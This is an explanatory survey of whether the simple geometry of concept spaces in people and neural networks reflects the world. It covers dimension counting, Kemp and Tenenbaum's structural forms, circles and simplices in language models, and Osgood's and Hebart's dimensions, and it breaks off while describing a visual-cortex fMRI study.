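# Whether the simple structure of learned concept spaces reflects the world

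## What a concept space is, and the three claims made about it

A concept space is a space whose points represent concepts or particular things, with more similar ones closer together. Psychologists build such spaces from people's ratings and judgements. Neural networks, computer models that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights, develop them during training. The spaces often look simple. A few dimensions account for most of the differences between the points, and the points tend to fall into a few arrangements, such as trees, rings, lines and grids. Researchers disagree about whether this simplicity reflects the world or something closer to the learner.

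To see how a concept space works, suppose someone rates five animals from 0 to 10 on two features.

| Animal | Size | Ferocity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mouse | 1 | 1 |
| Rabbit | 2 | 1 |
| Wolf | 5 | 8 |
| Lion | 7 | 9 |
| Cow | 8 | 2 |

Each row gives an animal's two coordinates, so each animal is a point on a plane, and the straight-line distance between two points measures how different the animals are. Mouse and rabbit are 1 unit apart, wolf and lion about 2.2, and mouse and lion 10. The cow is equally far from the mouse and the lion, at about 7.1 units. The glossary *What we mean when we say semantic* calls the two axes semantic dimensions, which are variables that distinguish one thing from another on some aspect of meaning.

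The distances depend on which features are chosen and how they are scaled. If size counts double, the cow's distance from the mouse grows to about 14, while its distance from the lion stays at about 7.3. The cow was equally similar to both and is now more similar to the lion, although the animals themselves haven't changed.

### How a neural network comes to have one

A neural network learns such points through training, without anyone giving it ratings like these. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyzes this process in a network simple enough to solve exactly. The input identifies an item (a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose), and the output is a set of properties, such as whether the item can move, fly or swim, or has bark or petals. Between the input and output is a hidden layer, a row of units whose activity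 the designers don't specify. After each example, the learning rule adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference between the predicted and observed properties. After some training, each item produces its own pattern of activity in the hidden layer. This pattern is a list of numbers, and so a point, and is called the item's representation, or embedding.

The points' positions depend on the correlations between items and properties. Saxe and colleagues split the table of those correlations into separate distinctions (animal against plant, bird against fish, flower against tree), each with a strength *s*. An item's coordinate along a distinction is its position on that distinction multiplied by the square root of how strongly the network has learned the distinction so far. Learning a distinction takes roughly (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε), where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate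 and ε is the small initial value of the weights. The network therefore learns strong distinctions first, so animals separate from plants before birds separate from fish.

A hidden layer compresses the data when it has fewer units than the data have distinctions. It cannot represent every distinction, and total error is smallest when it keeps the strongest and drops the weakest. A layer with room only for the average item and the animal–plant distinction would represent the canary and the salmon as the same point.

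Language models do this on a far larger scale. The brain-imaging study *Traces of Meaning Itself* describes one version of word2vec, a widely used word-embedding program, which learns to predict a missing word from the five words on either side of it. The vocabulary can exceed 100,000 words, while the hidden layer often has 300 units. The program must use the same few hundred numbers for a word in every context, so words with similar contexts acquire similar numbers. The underlying idea, which linguists called the distributional hypothesis long before word2vec, is that the similarity of two expressions depends on the similarity of the contexts in which they appear. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* traces this hypothesis back to the linguists Firth and Harris.

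Networks trained on material other than encyclopedias also seem to learn structured concepts. Huebner and Willits (2018), in *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences*, trained networks to predict the next words in 5 million words of speech addressed to children up to three years old, and the internal representations encoded what looked like abstract, structured knowledge. *Semantic Relatedness Emerges in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Designed for Object Recognition* reports that networks built to recognise objects in pictures arranged those objects in a hierarchy much like that of WordNet, a database in which people had sorted words by meaning. Those networks received no information about how the objects were related.

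### What a word embedding compresses

For word embeddings there is a fairly exact account of the thing compressed. It is a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which records for each pair of words how much more often they occur together than chance predicts:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / ( P(a) P(b) ) ]

Suppose "January" appears in 100 of 10,000 short stretches of text, and "snow" appears in 200. If the two words were independent, they would appear together in about 2 stretches. If they appear together in 8, the ratio of actual to expected is 4, and the PMI is log 4, about 1.39 in natural logarithms. Appearing together in 2 stretches would give a PMI of zero, and appearing together in 1 would give −0.69.

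*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier result that models such as word2vec learn the strongest patterns in a table very close to this one. The paper's table divides the difference between the observed rate and the chance rate by the average of the two, which gives 1.2 for "January" and "snow". A word's coordinate on each pattern is its place in the pattern times the square root of the pattern's strength. Saxe and colleagues' formula for canaries and oaks has the same form, although their network predicts properties rather than words.

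A latent variable, an unobserved quantity that influences many observed ones, is often what makes a pattern strong. The standard example is time of year, which has no column in the table but influences how often each month occurs with other months and with many other words. Karkada and colleagues found that how often two months co-occur depends only on the interval between them, and proved that this regularity arranges the months in a circle. When they removed every sentence in which two months co-occur, the circle remained at a moderate number of embedding dimensions because the rest of the vocabulary still contained information about the season.

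### Counting dimensions

Calling a space simple requires counting its dimensions, and the count depends on how "dimension" is defined. The most straightforward definition is the length of the list of numbers that represents each word, which is 300 in a typical word2vec model, but the model's designer chooses that length.

Principal components are a better starting point. The first is the direction in which a cloud of points varies most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. For the five animals above, the first component runs diagonally from small and mild to large and fierce, and it accounts for about 78% of the variance.

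Effective dimension is the number of directions that carry most of the variation, by some stated measure. One measure counts the components needed to reach a threshold share of the variance. Another, the participation ratio, is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. Physicists have long used it, and *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) uses it because it needs no threshold. If three components have variances of 6, 3 and 1, the participation ratio is 10²/(36 + 9 + 1) = 100/46, or about 2.2. The first two components hold 90% of the variance, so a 90% threshold gives two dimensions and a 95% threshold gives three.

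The ratio ranges from 1, when a single direction has all the variance, to the full number of dimensions, when all directions have equal shares. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, describes a channel between brain areas with ten nominal dimensions and an effective dimension close to two. In such a case, the other eight directions may still have some variance.

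Small samples lower the measured ratio. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) showed that, for large samples, the reciprocal of the measured ratio is approximately the reciprocal of the true ratio, plus one over the number of stimuli, plus one over the number of recorded units. If the true ratio is 100, measuring 100 units with 100 stimuli gives a ratio of about 33. A low effective dimension can therefore be partly due to a small sample, so Chun and colleagues propose a corrected estimator.

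Intrinsic dimension, by contrast, is the number of coordinates needed locally to move along the surface on which the points lie. For the months on their circle it is one, because the date alone fixes a position. A flat circle has a participation ratio of two, because it fills two principal components equally. If the circle also ripples, as Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts for embeddings, it spreads over more components, but its intrinsic dimension remains one.

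The formal definition of intrinsic dimension is based on how quickly the share of the data inside a ball around a point falls as the ball shrinks towards that point. Halving a small radius halves the share if the data lie on a line, and cuts it to a quarter if they lie on a sheet. In practice, researchers estimate the dimension from the distances between near neighbours. Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of a 512-number representation of faces at 16. When they mapped the representation down to 16 numbers, the rate of correct matches on one hard benchmark fell from about 71% to about 60%, so the mapping lost some information that was useful for matching.

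*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) gives a more general reason to distrust such estimates. Schulte and Rügamer point out that the layers of almost all neural networks stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, and they prove that such a map cannot raise the intrinsic dimension. Yet published estimates commonly rise through the early layers before falling, so the usual estimators do not track the intrinsic dimension there, even allowing for a constant bias.

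These counts don't show what a direction stands for, so researchers also use a probe, a simple model, usually linear, trained to predict a known quantity from representations. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. Karkada and colleagues used one to recover the numerical year from the embeddings of words for historical years, and found that the estimate improved with each added component. But when the number of components reached the number of training examples, the training error nearly vanished and the error on years outside the training set peaked. A probe with enough weights can fit any training data, so only its performance on other items is informative. Success on those items shows that the quantity is available in the representation, but the quantity may account for very little of the variance, and the network may not use it.

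### Simple, shared and true

Three claims about learned concept spaces are easy to confuse. The simplicity claim is that these spaces have few dimensions or few structural forms, where a structural form is the type of arrangement a set of concepts takes. The sharedness claim is that different learners arrive at the same structure. The correspondence claim is that the learned structure matches structure that exists in the world independently of the learner.

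Two learners can both have simple concept spaces that differ. If one sorts the five animals by size alone and the other by ferocity alone, each space has a single dimension, but the cow is next to the lion in the first and next to the mouse in the second. Real networks can also disagree. Saxe and colleagues trained two networks on the same task from large random starting weights. Both learned the same mapping from items to properties, but the similarities among their hidden representations differed. When a pair started from small weights, those similarities were nearly identical, although individual units still behaved differently across the two networks. Whether learners agree therefore depends on how they learn as well as on what they learn from.

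Learners can also agree on something false. Partway through training, Saxe and colleagues' network predicts to some degree that a salmon can fly. It has learned to separate animals from plants but has barely learned to separate birds from fish, and one of the two animals in its training data flies. Two networks that start from small weights and are trained on the same examples will both go through this stage, and if training stopped there, they would agree closely and both be wrong. A hidden layer too narrow to represent the bird–fish distinction would make the error permanent.

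Correspondence can hold without either of the others. The size learner and the ferocity learner may each be right about the animals. A true description can also be enormous. In the essay *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a space with a dimension for every characteristic of a thing, where a single robin's position includes millions of coordinates for its DNA.

### Where the structure might come from

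The simple structure of a concept space could come from the world, the data, human minds or the method, and more than one of these may contribute in a given case. Yudkowsky points to the world, holding that birds already formed a cluster of similar things before anyone made a category of them. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that increasingly capable models converge on one shared statistical model of reality, is a similar view. The data could also explain the structure, since Karkada and colleagues derive the circle of months from regularities in text, and *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the derivation to other symmetries, including one among musical chords that yields the circle of fifths. Human minds could explain it too, because people's perception and conventions settle which things they treat as alike, how they divide up the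 year and what they write down. Finally, the structure could come from the method. A learner that has to represent many items with a few hundred units will keep the broad distinctions and lose the fine ones, and an analyst who plots only the first two principal components will see a flat picture whatever the other components contain.

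## The few structural forms found in concepts

For centuries European naturalists arranged living things in a single line, the great chain of being, by their degree of perfection. In 1735 Linnaeus proposed a tree instead. Mendeleev similarly reorganized the chemical elements in his periodic table of 1869, which he used to predict undiscovered elements. Both men changed the form of the structure, which most methods for finding structure in data can't do because they assume a form at the start. Clustering algorithms divide data into separate groups, hierarchical clustering builds a tree, and principal component analysis fits a flat space.

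Kemp and Tenenbaum (2008), in *The discovery of structural form*, presented an algorithm that compares eight structural forms and picks the one that best accounts for the data. Kemp (2008), in *The acquisition of inductive constraints*, gives a longer account of the same work. The algorithm describes a domain as a graph with one of these forms, made of nodes joined by links. Each node usually holds one item or a group of similar items.

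| Form | Arrangement of the nodes |
| --- | --- |
| Partition | Separate groups with no links |
| Chain | A line, each node linked to the next |
| Order | A line, each node linked to every later one |
| Ring | A chain whose ends join |
| Hierarchy | Branches, with items at the branching points as well as the tips |
| Tree | Branches, with items only at the tips |
| Grid | Two chains crossed |
| Cylinder | A chain crossed with a ring |

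The first six forms each grow from a single node by repeated splitting, and each has its own rule for connecting the two nodes that replace the old one. In a chain, the two new nodes link to each other, one takes over the old node's link to its predecessor, and the other takes over the link to its successor. In an order, the new nodes link to each other and both keep all the old node's links. In a partition, the nodes have no links. The ring starts from a node linked to itself, so splitting it leaves a closed loop. The algorithm builds grids and cylinders by growing their two dimensions separately and crossing them, so these forms need no rule of their own. Kemp also shows that all six rules are special cases of a more general rule, which generates many other forms he did not test.

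### How the algorithm scores a graph

The algorithm looks for the form F and the particular graph S that are together most probable given the data D:

P(S, F | D) ∝ P(D | S) × P(S | F) × P(F)

The last term gives every form the same probability in advance, so the other two decide the result.

P(D | S) measures fit and is high when neighbours in the graph have similar features. Suppose a chain runs robin, finch, trout, salmon, with each animal on its own node and every link of length one. The feature "has feathers" takes the values 1, 1, 0, 0 and changes once along the chain. If the order is robin, trout, finch, salmon, it changes three times. The probability of a feature falls exponentially with half the sum of the squared differences across links, so the first chain makes this feature e^(−0.5) / e^(−1.5), or about 2.7, times as probable as the second. Ten features with the same pattern would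 make it about 22,000 times as probable.

P(S | F) measures simplicity in two ways. Each additional node lowers the logarithm of the probability by 3, which divides the probability by about 20. Probability is also divided among all the graphs of a form, so each graph of a more flexible form has a lower probability. For example, five items can be placed in 12 ways on a five-node ring, 15 ways at the tips of a tree, 60 ways on a chain and 125 ways on a hierarchy.

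Some penalty of this kind is necessary. Every chain is a special case of a grid, so the best grid always fits at least as well as the best chain. An algorithm that selected structures by fit alone would never choose a chain, even for data generated by one.

There are too many graphs to score them all, so the algorithm runs a separate search for each form. At each step it tries splitting and merging groups and keeps the best change. The result depends partly on chance, so for the animal data Kemp ran the search ten times and kept the highest score. He also tested the method on artificial data generated from a partition, a chain, a ring, a tree and a grid. It picked the correct form each time, but by very different margins. For the chain data, the chain was only about twice as probable as a grid. For the grid data, the grid's log probability was 2,245 higher than the next form's.

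### Which form won

Kemp then applied the algorithm to five sets of real data, with all eight forms competing.

| Items | Data | Winning form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 33 animals | One person's yes-or-no judgements on 106 features | Tree |
| 13 US Supreme Court judges | Votes in 1,596 cases | Chain |
| 14 pure-wavelength colours | People's judgements of how similar each pair looks | Ring |
| 16 computer-generated faces | Pixel-by-pixel distances between images | Grid |
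| 35 world cities | Distances along the earth's surface | Cylinder |

The winning graphs are easy to interpret. The tree has branches for mammals, birds and insects, with smaller ones for primates and rodents. The chain runs from the liberal judges Marshall and Brennan to the conservatives Thomas and Scalia. The ring is the colour circle that Newton described.

The animal result is less decisive than it looks. The best tree was about 10 times as probable as the best hierarchy and about 150 times as probable as the best chain. On the logarithmic scale these leads are about 2.3 and 5, so the first is smaller than the penalty for one additional node. One might expect 106 features to separate Linnaeus's tree from the great chain of being more clearly, and the features all came from a single person. For the judges, the runner-up was the hierarchy, which can always take the form of a chain.

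The faces and the cities are useful tests because their true structure was known. Kemp had generated the faces from four levels of masculinity crossed with four levels of race, and the grid recovered both dimensions. The cities lie on a sphere, but the list of forms doesn't include one. The algorithm chose a cylinder, with latitude roughly along its length and longitude around it. Kemp notes that a sphere would presumably have scored higher. The algorithm can only choose the best of the available forms, so its choice can be wrong about the world even when the data are accurate.

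Kemp also applied a version of the method to relations between individuals, using several variants of five of the forms. Displays of submission among sooty mangabeys, a species of monkey, gave an order. Friendships among 67 prison inmates gave a partition into cliques. The trade in armshells among 20 New Guinea communities gave a ring, matching the anthropologist Malinowski's account of this exchange system, the Kula ring. For 13 members of George W. Bush's administration, Kemp counted Google results for phrases such as "Bush told Rice", and the resulting hierarchy closely matched the chart of who reported to whom.

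The form the algorithm chooses also depends on how much data it has. Kemp held the similarities among the animals fixed and changed only the number of features they were assumed to be based on. The algorithm chose separate clusters with 5 features, a small tree with 20, and the full tree with 110, because more features gave it stronger evidence to weigh against the penalty for complexity. A simple result can therefore mean that the domain is simple or that the learner hasn't seen enough of it.

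### Replacing the list with a preference for few links

One objection is that the algorithm could only find the forms Kemp and Tenenbaum gave it. In *Induction as model selection*, a commentary on the paper, the psychologist Keith Holyoak describes the forms as a "library" available for any data, and treats their availability as the most basic constraint on what the algorithm can learn. He adds that a more abstract grammar could generate the library. That would make the list less arbitrary, but the researchers would still have to supply the grammar.

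Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2018), in *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation*, took the list away. Their algorithm considers every possible pattern of links between groups of items, and its only preference is for few links:

P(S) ∝ exp(−β × number of links)

In most of their tests β was 6, so a link was worth adding only if it made the data about 400 times as probable. They favored sparse graphs because the familiar forms are all sparse. A ring of 14 nodes has 14 links out of a possible 91, and a chain has 13. But most sparse graphs are neither rings nor chains, so this preference still allows many other outcomes.

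The algorithm did well on artificial data, including on some graphs outside the original list. It recovered a ring of trees in all ten runs. It never recovered a chain exactly, because merging the last two items at each end used fewer links, but it kept the items in the right order.

The results on real data were mixed. The colours again formed a ring, this time an exact one, although nothing in the algorithm specified rings. The judges again lay on a line from liberal to conservative, but with two extra links and one gap among the conservatives. The animals formed a tree-like backbone with links across its branches, which placed the aquatic mammals near the fish and the penguin as well as other mammals. The faces varied along the two expected dimensions but didn't form a strict grid. Lake and colleagues did not repeat the test on world cities.

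Departures from the simple forms often carry information. A dolphin is related to other mammals by descent but resembles fish in habitat and shape, and a strict tree can represent only one of these relationships. Kemp assumed for simplicity that each domain has a single best representation, but acknowledged that animals can have both an anatomical and an ecological one.

Two larger datasets fitted none of the simple forms. One contained the votes of 98 US senators on 696 questions. The algorithm separated the parties and joined them only through the Democrat Ben Nelson and the Republicans Olympia Snowe and Susan Collins, but the links within each party followed no simple pattern. The other contained ratings of 200 common objects on 218 properties. The algorithm arranged the objects in a sparse but complex network with regions for animals, artifacts, places, and food and drink. Lake and colleagues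 raised β to 18 for both datasets to make the graphs easier to read. They say they know of no general procedure for setting it, so the analyst partly chooses how tidy a graph looks.

Lake and colleagues also tested whether the tidy forms matter for predicting people's reasoning. In one task, people judged how strongly a fact about some mammals supports the same fact about others. For example, if cows and chimps need biotin to make haemoglobin, do horses need it too? Predictions from a sparse graph correlated with people's rankings at 0.89 and 0.91 on two sets of such arguments, and predictions from a strict tree did about as well. When they lowered β to 1, the graph became tangled and hard to interpret, but the correlations were still 0.94 and 0.87. A strict tree is therefore sufficient to explain these judgements but not necessary. For similar questions about US cities, the sparse graph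 did much better than a tree and somewhat worse than a flat map.

So the ring of colours and the line of judges don't depend on a list of forms, although the line has exceptions. They may still depend on a preference for simplicity, because Lake and colleagues replaced one such preference with a weaker one.

### Shapes inside language models

Researchers have found some of the same shapes, and a few others, in the representations of language models, although these models have no list of forms and no explicit penalty on links.

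The best-known form is the parallelogram. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig reported in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* that analogies correspond to roughly parallel steps between words. Adding the step from "man" to "woman" to "king" gives a point near "queen". The method correctly answered almost 40% of a set of grammatical analogies, such as those between singular and plural nouns. However, the usual scoring rule excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. Tal Linzen pointed out in 2016, in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, that without this rule the nearest word is often one of those three. The parallelograms are therefore looser than the "king" and "queen" example suggests.

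Many later studies use sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call each direction a feature and work out its meaning by reading the passages in which it is active.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels, Eric Michaud and colleagues used them to look for concepts that can't be represented by a single direction. They grouped features that point in similar directions, rebuilt the model's activity from one group at a time, and plotted the principal components. In GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, the days of the week and the months each lay in order around a circle.

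To test whether models use the circles seen in plots of their representations, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, covering all 49 combinations for weekdays and all 144 for months. Mistral 7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, answered 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B, a slightly larger model, answered 29 and 143 correctly. Changing only the circular part of these models' activity changed their answers in the expected way, which is evidence that they use the circle. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 questions correctly, close to the 7 and 12 expected from guessing, so a model can have a circle in its representations without being able to use it for this task.

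A set of categories reportedly forms a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to any number of corners. Four categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish would lie at the corners of a tetrahedron. Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and colleagues derived this in 2024 in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They also derived that the step from a broad category to a narrower one, such as from animal to bird, is perpendicular to the direction of the broad category. They tested both predictions on Google's Gemma model, using more than 900 categories from WordNet, and reported that the model's representations matched them.

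In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Satvik Golechha, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues argue that both patterns arise trivially in spaces with many dimensions and appear even where they shouldn't, which is a serious problem for the result. Simplices are easy to get, because any four points that don't share a plane form a tetrahedron. Right angles can be easy to get too. Park and colleagues first rescale the word vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, and with thousands of dimensions this leaves most pairs of words nearly perpendicular. If four words have perpendicular vectors of length one, and a category's vector is the average of its words' vectors, then the average of all four is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and the average of the first two is (½, ½, 0, 0). The step from the first average to the second is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is exactly perpendicular to the overall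 average, whether or not the first two words have anything in common.

Park and colleagues also have evidence, independent of the angles, that the model represents the categories. They estimated each category's direction from some of its words and found that the direction also picked out words they hadn't used. This shows that the model distinguishes birds, for example, from other things.

Yuxiao Li, Eric Michaud and colleagues surveyed sparse-autoencoder features as a whole in *The Geometry of Concepts*, also in 2024, using features from Google's Gemma 2 models. They describe structure at three scales:

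- At the smallest scale they looked for parallelograms and trapezoids. Their initial search found mostly noise. The shapes became much clearer when they removed directions that carry irrelevant information, such as the length of a word.
- At the middle scale, features that are active in the same stretches of text also tend to lie in the same region of the space. Features for mathematics and computer code form one such region, which Li and colleagues compare to a lobe of the brain. The grouping was far stronger than a random arrangement would give.
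- At the largest scale the cloud of features is not round. The variance along successive principal components falls roughly as a power of their rank, and it falls fastest in the middle layers of the model.

Only the smallest of these scales has a shape one could draw. Like Lake and colleagues' network of 200 objects, the middle scale has recognisable regions but no simple overall form.

More recent work has mostly found curves. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, 2025) reported that several mid-sized models represent whole numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of different periods. A helix winds around a cylinder, so it is close to the cylinder on Kemp and Tenenbaum's list. The 2026 derivations of the circle of months and the circle of fifths allow researchers to predict a shape before they look for it, which was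 rare for the forms found earlier.

### Concepts or tests

Kemp observes that his simple rules generate many of the forms that psychologists discuss and that data-analysis algorithms assume. He takes the popularity of these forms to suggest both that they are useful for describing the world and that they come naturally to scientists trying to describe it. These are different explanations of why the list of forms is short, and the second could be true even if the world isn't simple.

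Kemp's experiments give the second some support. Twelve people learned who sent envelopes to whom in a small company, and then drew a plausible arrangement for a larger company in the same industry. When the first company was a chain, a ring, a partition, a hierarchy or an order, at least five of the twelve drew a larger example of the same form. When it had no recognisable form, no answer came up more than twice. People readily see these forms and extend them after a single example, and researchers probably do too. Similarly, Holyoak says that primatologists clearly have the monkeys' dominance order in mind, but he doubts that the monkeys do.

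The choice of concepts matters at least as much. The cleanest results come from small, closed sets such as 14 colours, 12 months and 7 weekdays, and people already describe the calendar as a cycle. Nobody expected a particular shape for 200 assorted objects, and when Lake and colleagues analysed them without a list of possible forms, no simple shape appeared. The same holds for the tens of thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder. A catalogue built from weekdays and hues will contain many rings, but it provides little evidence about concepts such as "ladder" or "mustard".

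But the forms can't all be products of the search. Lake and colleagues' algorithm had no built-in ring form and still produced a ring from the colour judgements. Engels and colleagues' method groups features by direction without specifying a circle, and changing the circle it found changed the models' answers. The simplicity claim is well supported for these cases, but much less so for concepts in general.

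Researchers also find shapes outside the usual list when they have a reason to look for them. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues trained a small language model on sequences from an artificial process with three hidden states. Probability theory implies that an ideal predictor's beliefs about the hidden state, plotted inside a triangle, form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The researchers used a linear probe and found that fractal in the model's activity. A search limited to trees, rings, chains and grids would have missed it, though the data were artificial and the hidden states were not human concepts.

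## How many dimensions concept spaces have

Published counts of the dimensions in a concept space range from three to several thousand. The lowest comes from people's ratings of words, and the highest from recordings of visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. The studies used different material and counting rules, so the counts conflict less than they seem to.

### Three dimensions in ratings of words

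In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues developed the semantic differential, which measures what a word means to people by asking them to place it on scales between opposite adjectives. In *The Measurement of Meaning*, Osgood (1957) took most of the scales from ordinary usage by having about 200 students listen to 40 nouns and write down the first adjective that came to mind for each. The most common adjectives, plus a few sensory ones, gave 50 scales. Another 100 students then rated 20 concepts, including "boulder", "sin", "mother" and "tornado", on all 50 scales, each with seven steps.

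Each scale therefore had 2,000 ratings. Osgood calculated the correlation between every pair of scales across these ratings, then applied factor analysis, a method related to principal component analysis that describes the correlations using a few underlying variables. Three factors had a clear meaning.

| Factor | Typical scales | Share of total variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation | good–bad, beautiful–ugly, kind–cruel | 33.8% |
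| Potency | large–small, strong–weak, heavy–light | 7.6% |
| Activity | fast–slow, active–passive, hot–cold | 6.2% |

Together the three factors explained about 48% of the variance, compared with the 6% that three factors would explain if the 50 scales were unrelated. Osgood attributed part of the rest to unreliable ratings and part to further dimensions that might appear in a larger study. The factors explained scales for physical qualities least well, accounting for less than a third of the variance in red–green, wet–dry and near–far.

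The size of the first factor also depends on the choice of scales. Nearly half of the 50 most common adjectives were evaluative. If 25 of 50 scales were exact synonyms of good–bad, a single factor would account for at least half the variance, however many dimensions the other 25 had. Osgood recognised this bias and chose the scales for a later analysis from Roget's Thesaurus.

Osgood also checked whether the factors depended on the 20 concepts. Forty other students saw the same pairs of adjectives with no concept attached and circled which word in a pair went best with a given adjective, for example whether "sharp" goes with "relaxed" or "tense". Even after he rotated the new dimensions to match the old factors as closely as possible, activity correlated with its old factor at only 0.68 and potency at 0.45, while evaluation correlated at 0.97. Evaluation is therefore much better established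 than the other two.

### The same pattern in language models

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for these dimensions in three sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They used the input embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or piece of a word) before the model processes its context. They compared these with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated words on scales like Osgood's. The comparison covered 301 words and 28 scales.

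The direction for a scale such as kind–cruel is the average of ten differences, each between the embeddings of two opposite words and scaled to the same length. A word's score on the scale is its embedding's cosine similarity with that direction, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. These scores correlated with the human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale.

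Three principal components accounted for 40 to 55% of the variance in the scores, compared with about 11% if the scales were unrelated. The first component was again evaluation, and the third was roughly activity. The second was closer to vibrancy than to potency, running from words like "plain" to words like "spicy". The angles between the 28 directions also resembled the correlations between people's ratings. Two directions tended to align more closely when people's ratings on those scales were more positively correlated, and the correlation between the two measures was 0.76 in the middle-sized model.

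A lack of dimensions doesn't explain this alignment, because a space with more than a thousand dimensions can hold an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions. When Kozlowski and colleagues rescaled the space so that it varied equally in every direction, which removes much of the alignment, the average match with human ratings fell by about 20%.

They then tested whether the alignment affects what a model does. They moved the vector for a word such as "winter" towards "beautiful" by about a third of its length, and asked the model whether it associated winter more with "kind" or "cruel". The better aligned the two directions were, the more the answer shifted. In the smallest model, the most closely aligned pairs shifted the answer by about 10 percentage points on average. The larger models showed the same relationship with smaller effects, and so did models from the Llama 3 and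 Qwen 2.5 families.

In a follow-up, *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) moved from the input embeddings to the activity of deeper layers in two Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion weights. They scored 360 words on 32 scales, and three components explained more than 70% of the variance in the scores. When they analysed the directions of the 32 scales without the words, three components explained a little over 45% of the variance in the smaller model and a little over 33% in the larger one.

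The gap arises because scores can be correlated even when directions are perpendicular. Size and ferocity could be perpendicular directions in a model, but if most large animals on a word list are also fierce, their scores will be correlated. The count from the scores therefore depends partly on which words are on the list. Even the lower figures are well above the 9% or so that three of 32 perpendicular directions would account for.

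### Forty-nine dimensions in judgements of objects

Rating scales can only reveal distinctions that the researcher has thought to ask about. Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements*, avoided using scales by showing people photographs of three objects at a time, from a set of 1,854, and asking which was the odd one out. The third object provides a context for comparing the other two, and this context changes from trial to trial. An earlier paper on the data, *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together as food if the third object is a table but perhaps not if it is wine.

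*How the mind sees the world* (Riesenhuber, 2020), a commentary on the study, describes how the model works. About 5,000 people gave 1.46 million answers, covering only 0.14% of the possible sets of three objects. A small neural network learned to predict the answers by giving each object a position on 90 dimensions. No coordinate could be negative, and a penalty pushed most of them to zero. After training, Hebart and colleagues dropped the dimensions with low weights, which left 49. Training from different starting values gave similar results.

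Most of the 49 dimensions were easy to name, such as "food-related" or "red". In a test of the model, new participants judged every possible set of three from 48 objects. The model predicted the objects' similarities almost as well as was possible given how much the participants disagreed. Far fewer dimensions were needed for any one object, since 6 to 11, chosen separately for each object, were enough to achieve 95 to 99% of the model's performance.

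Hebart and colleagues call this space "fairly low-dimensional", but their count rises with more data, much as Kemp's tree of animals grew with the number of features. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* uses a later model of the same 1,854 objects, which has 66 dimensions and is based on 4.7 million judgements. The count also depends on the domain. *Core dimensions of human material perception* reports 36 dimensions for photographs of 200 materials. Replacing pictures with words made little difference, since *Comparing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Object Images and Object Nouns* reports 50 dimensions for 1,388 nouns.

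AI models give similar results on the same task. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which Du and colleagues analysed odd-one-out choices from people, ChatGPT-3.5, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images. They obtained a 66-dimensional space for each, and the models' spaces aligned strongly with the human one. The equal counts are weaker evidence of similarity than the alignment, because the same fitting method produced all three spaces. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists the names of the human dimensions, which range from "animal-related" and "transportation-related" to "tubular" and "orange". Several names join two ideas, such as "wood-related or brown", so the number of dimensions is not exactly the number of separate concepts.

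### Thousands of dimensions in visual cortex

A group led by Michael Bonner at Johns Hopkins University has found no such limited set in the brain. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, 2024) uses functional MRI recordings from people who each viewed about 10,000 photographs several times. Functional MRI tracks blood flow in small blocks of brain tissue.

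Gauthaman and colleagues compared the responses from two viewings of the same photographs, because ordinary principal component analysis would treat noise in such recordings as extra dimensions. They used some of the photographs to find directions along which the two sets of responses varied together, then measured the shared variation on other photographs. Noise differs from one viewing to the next, so on average it adds nothing to the shared variation.

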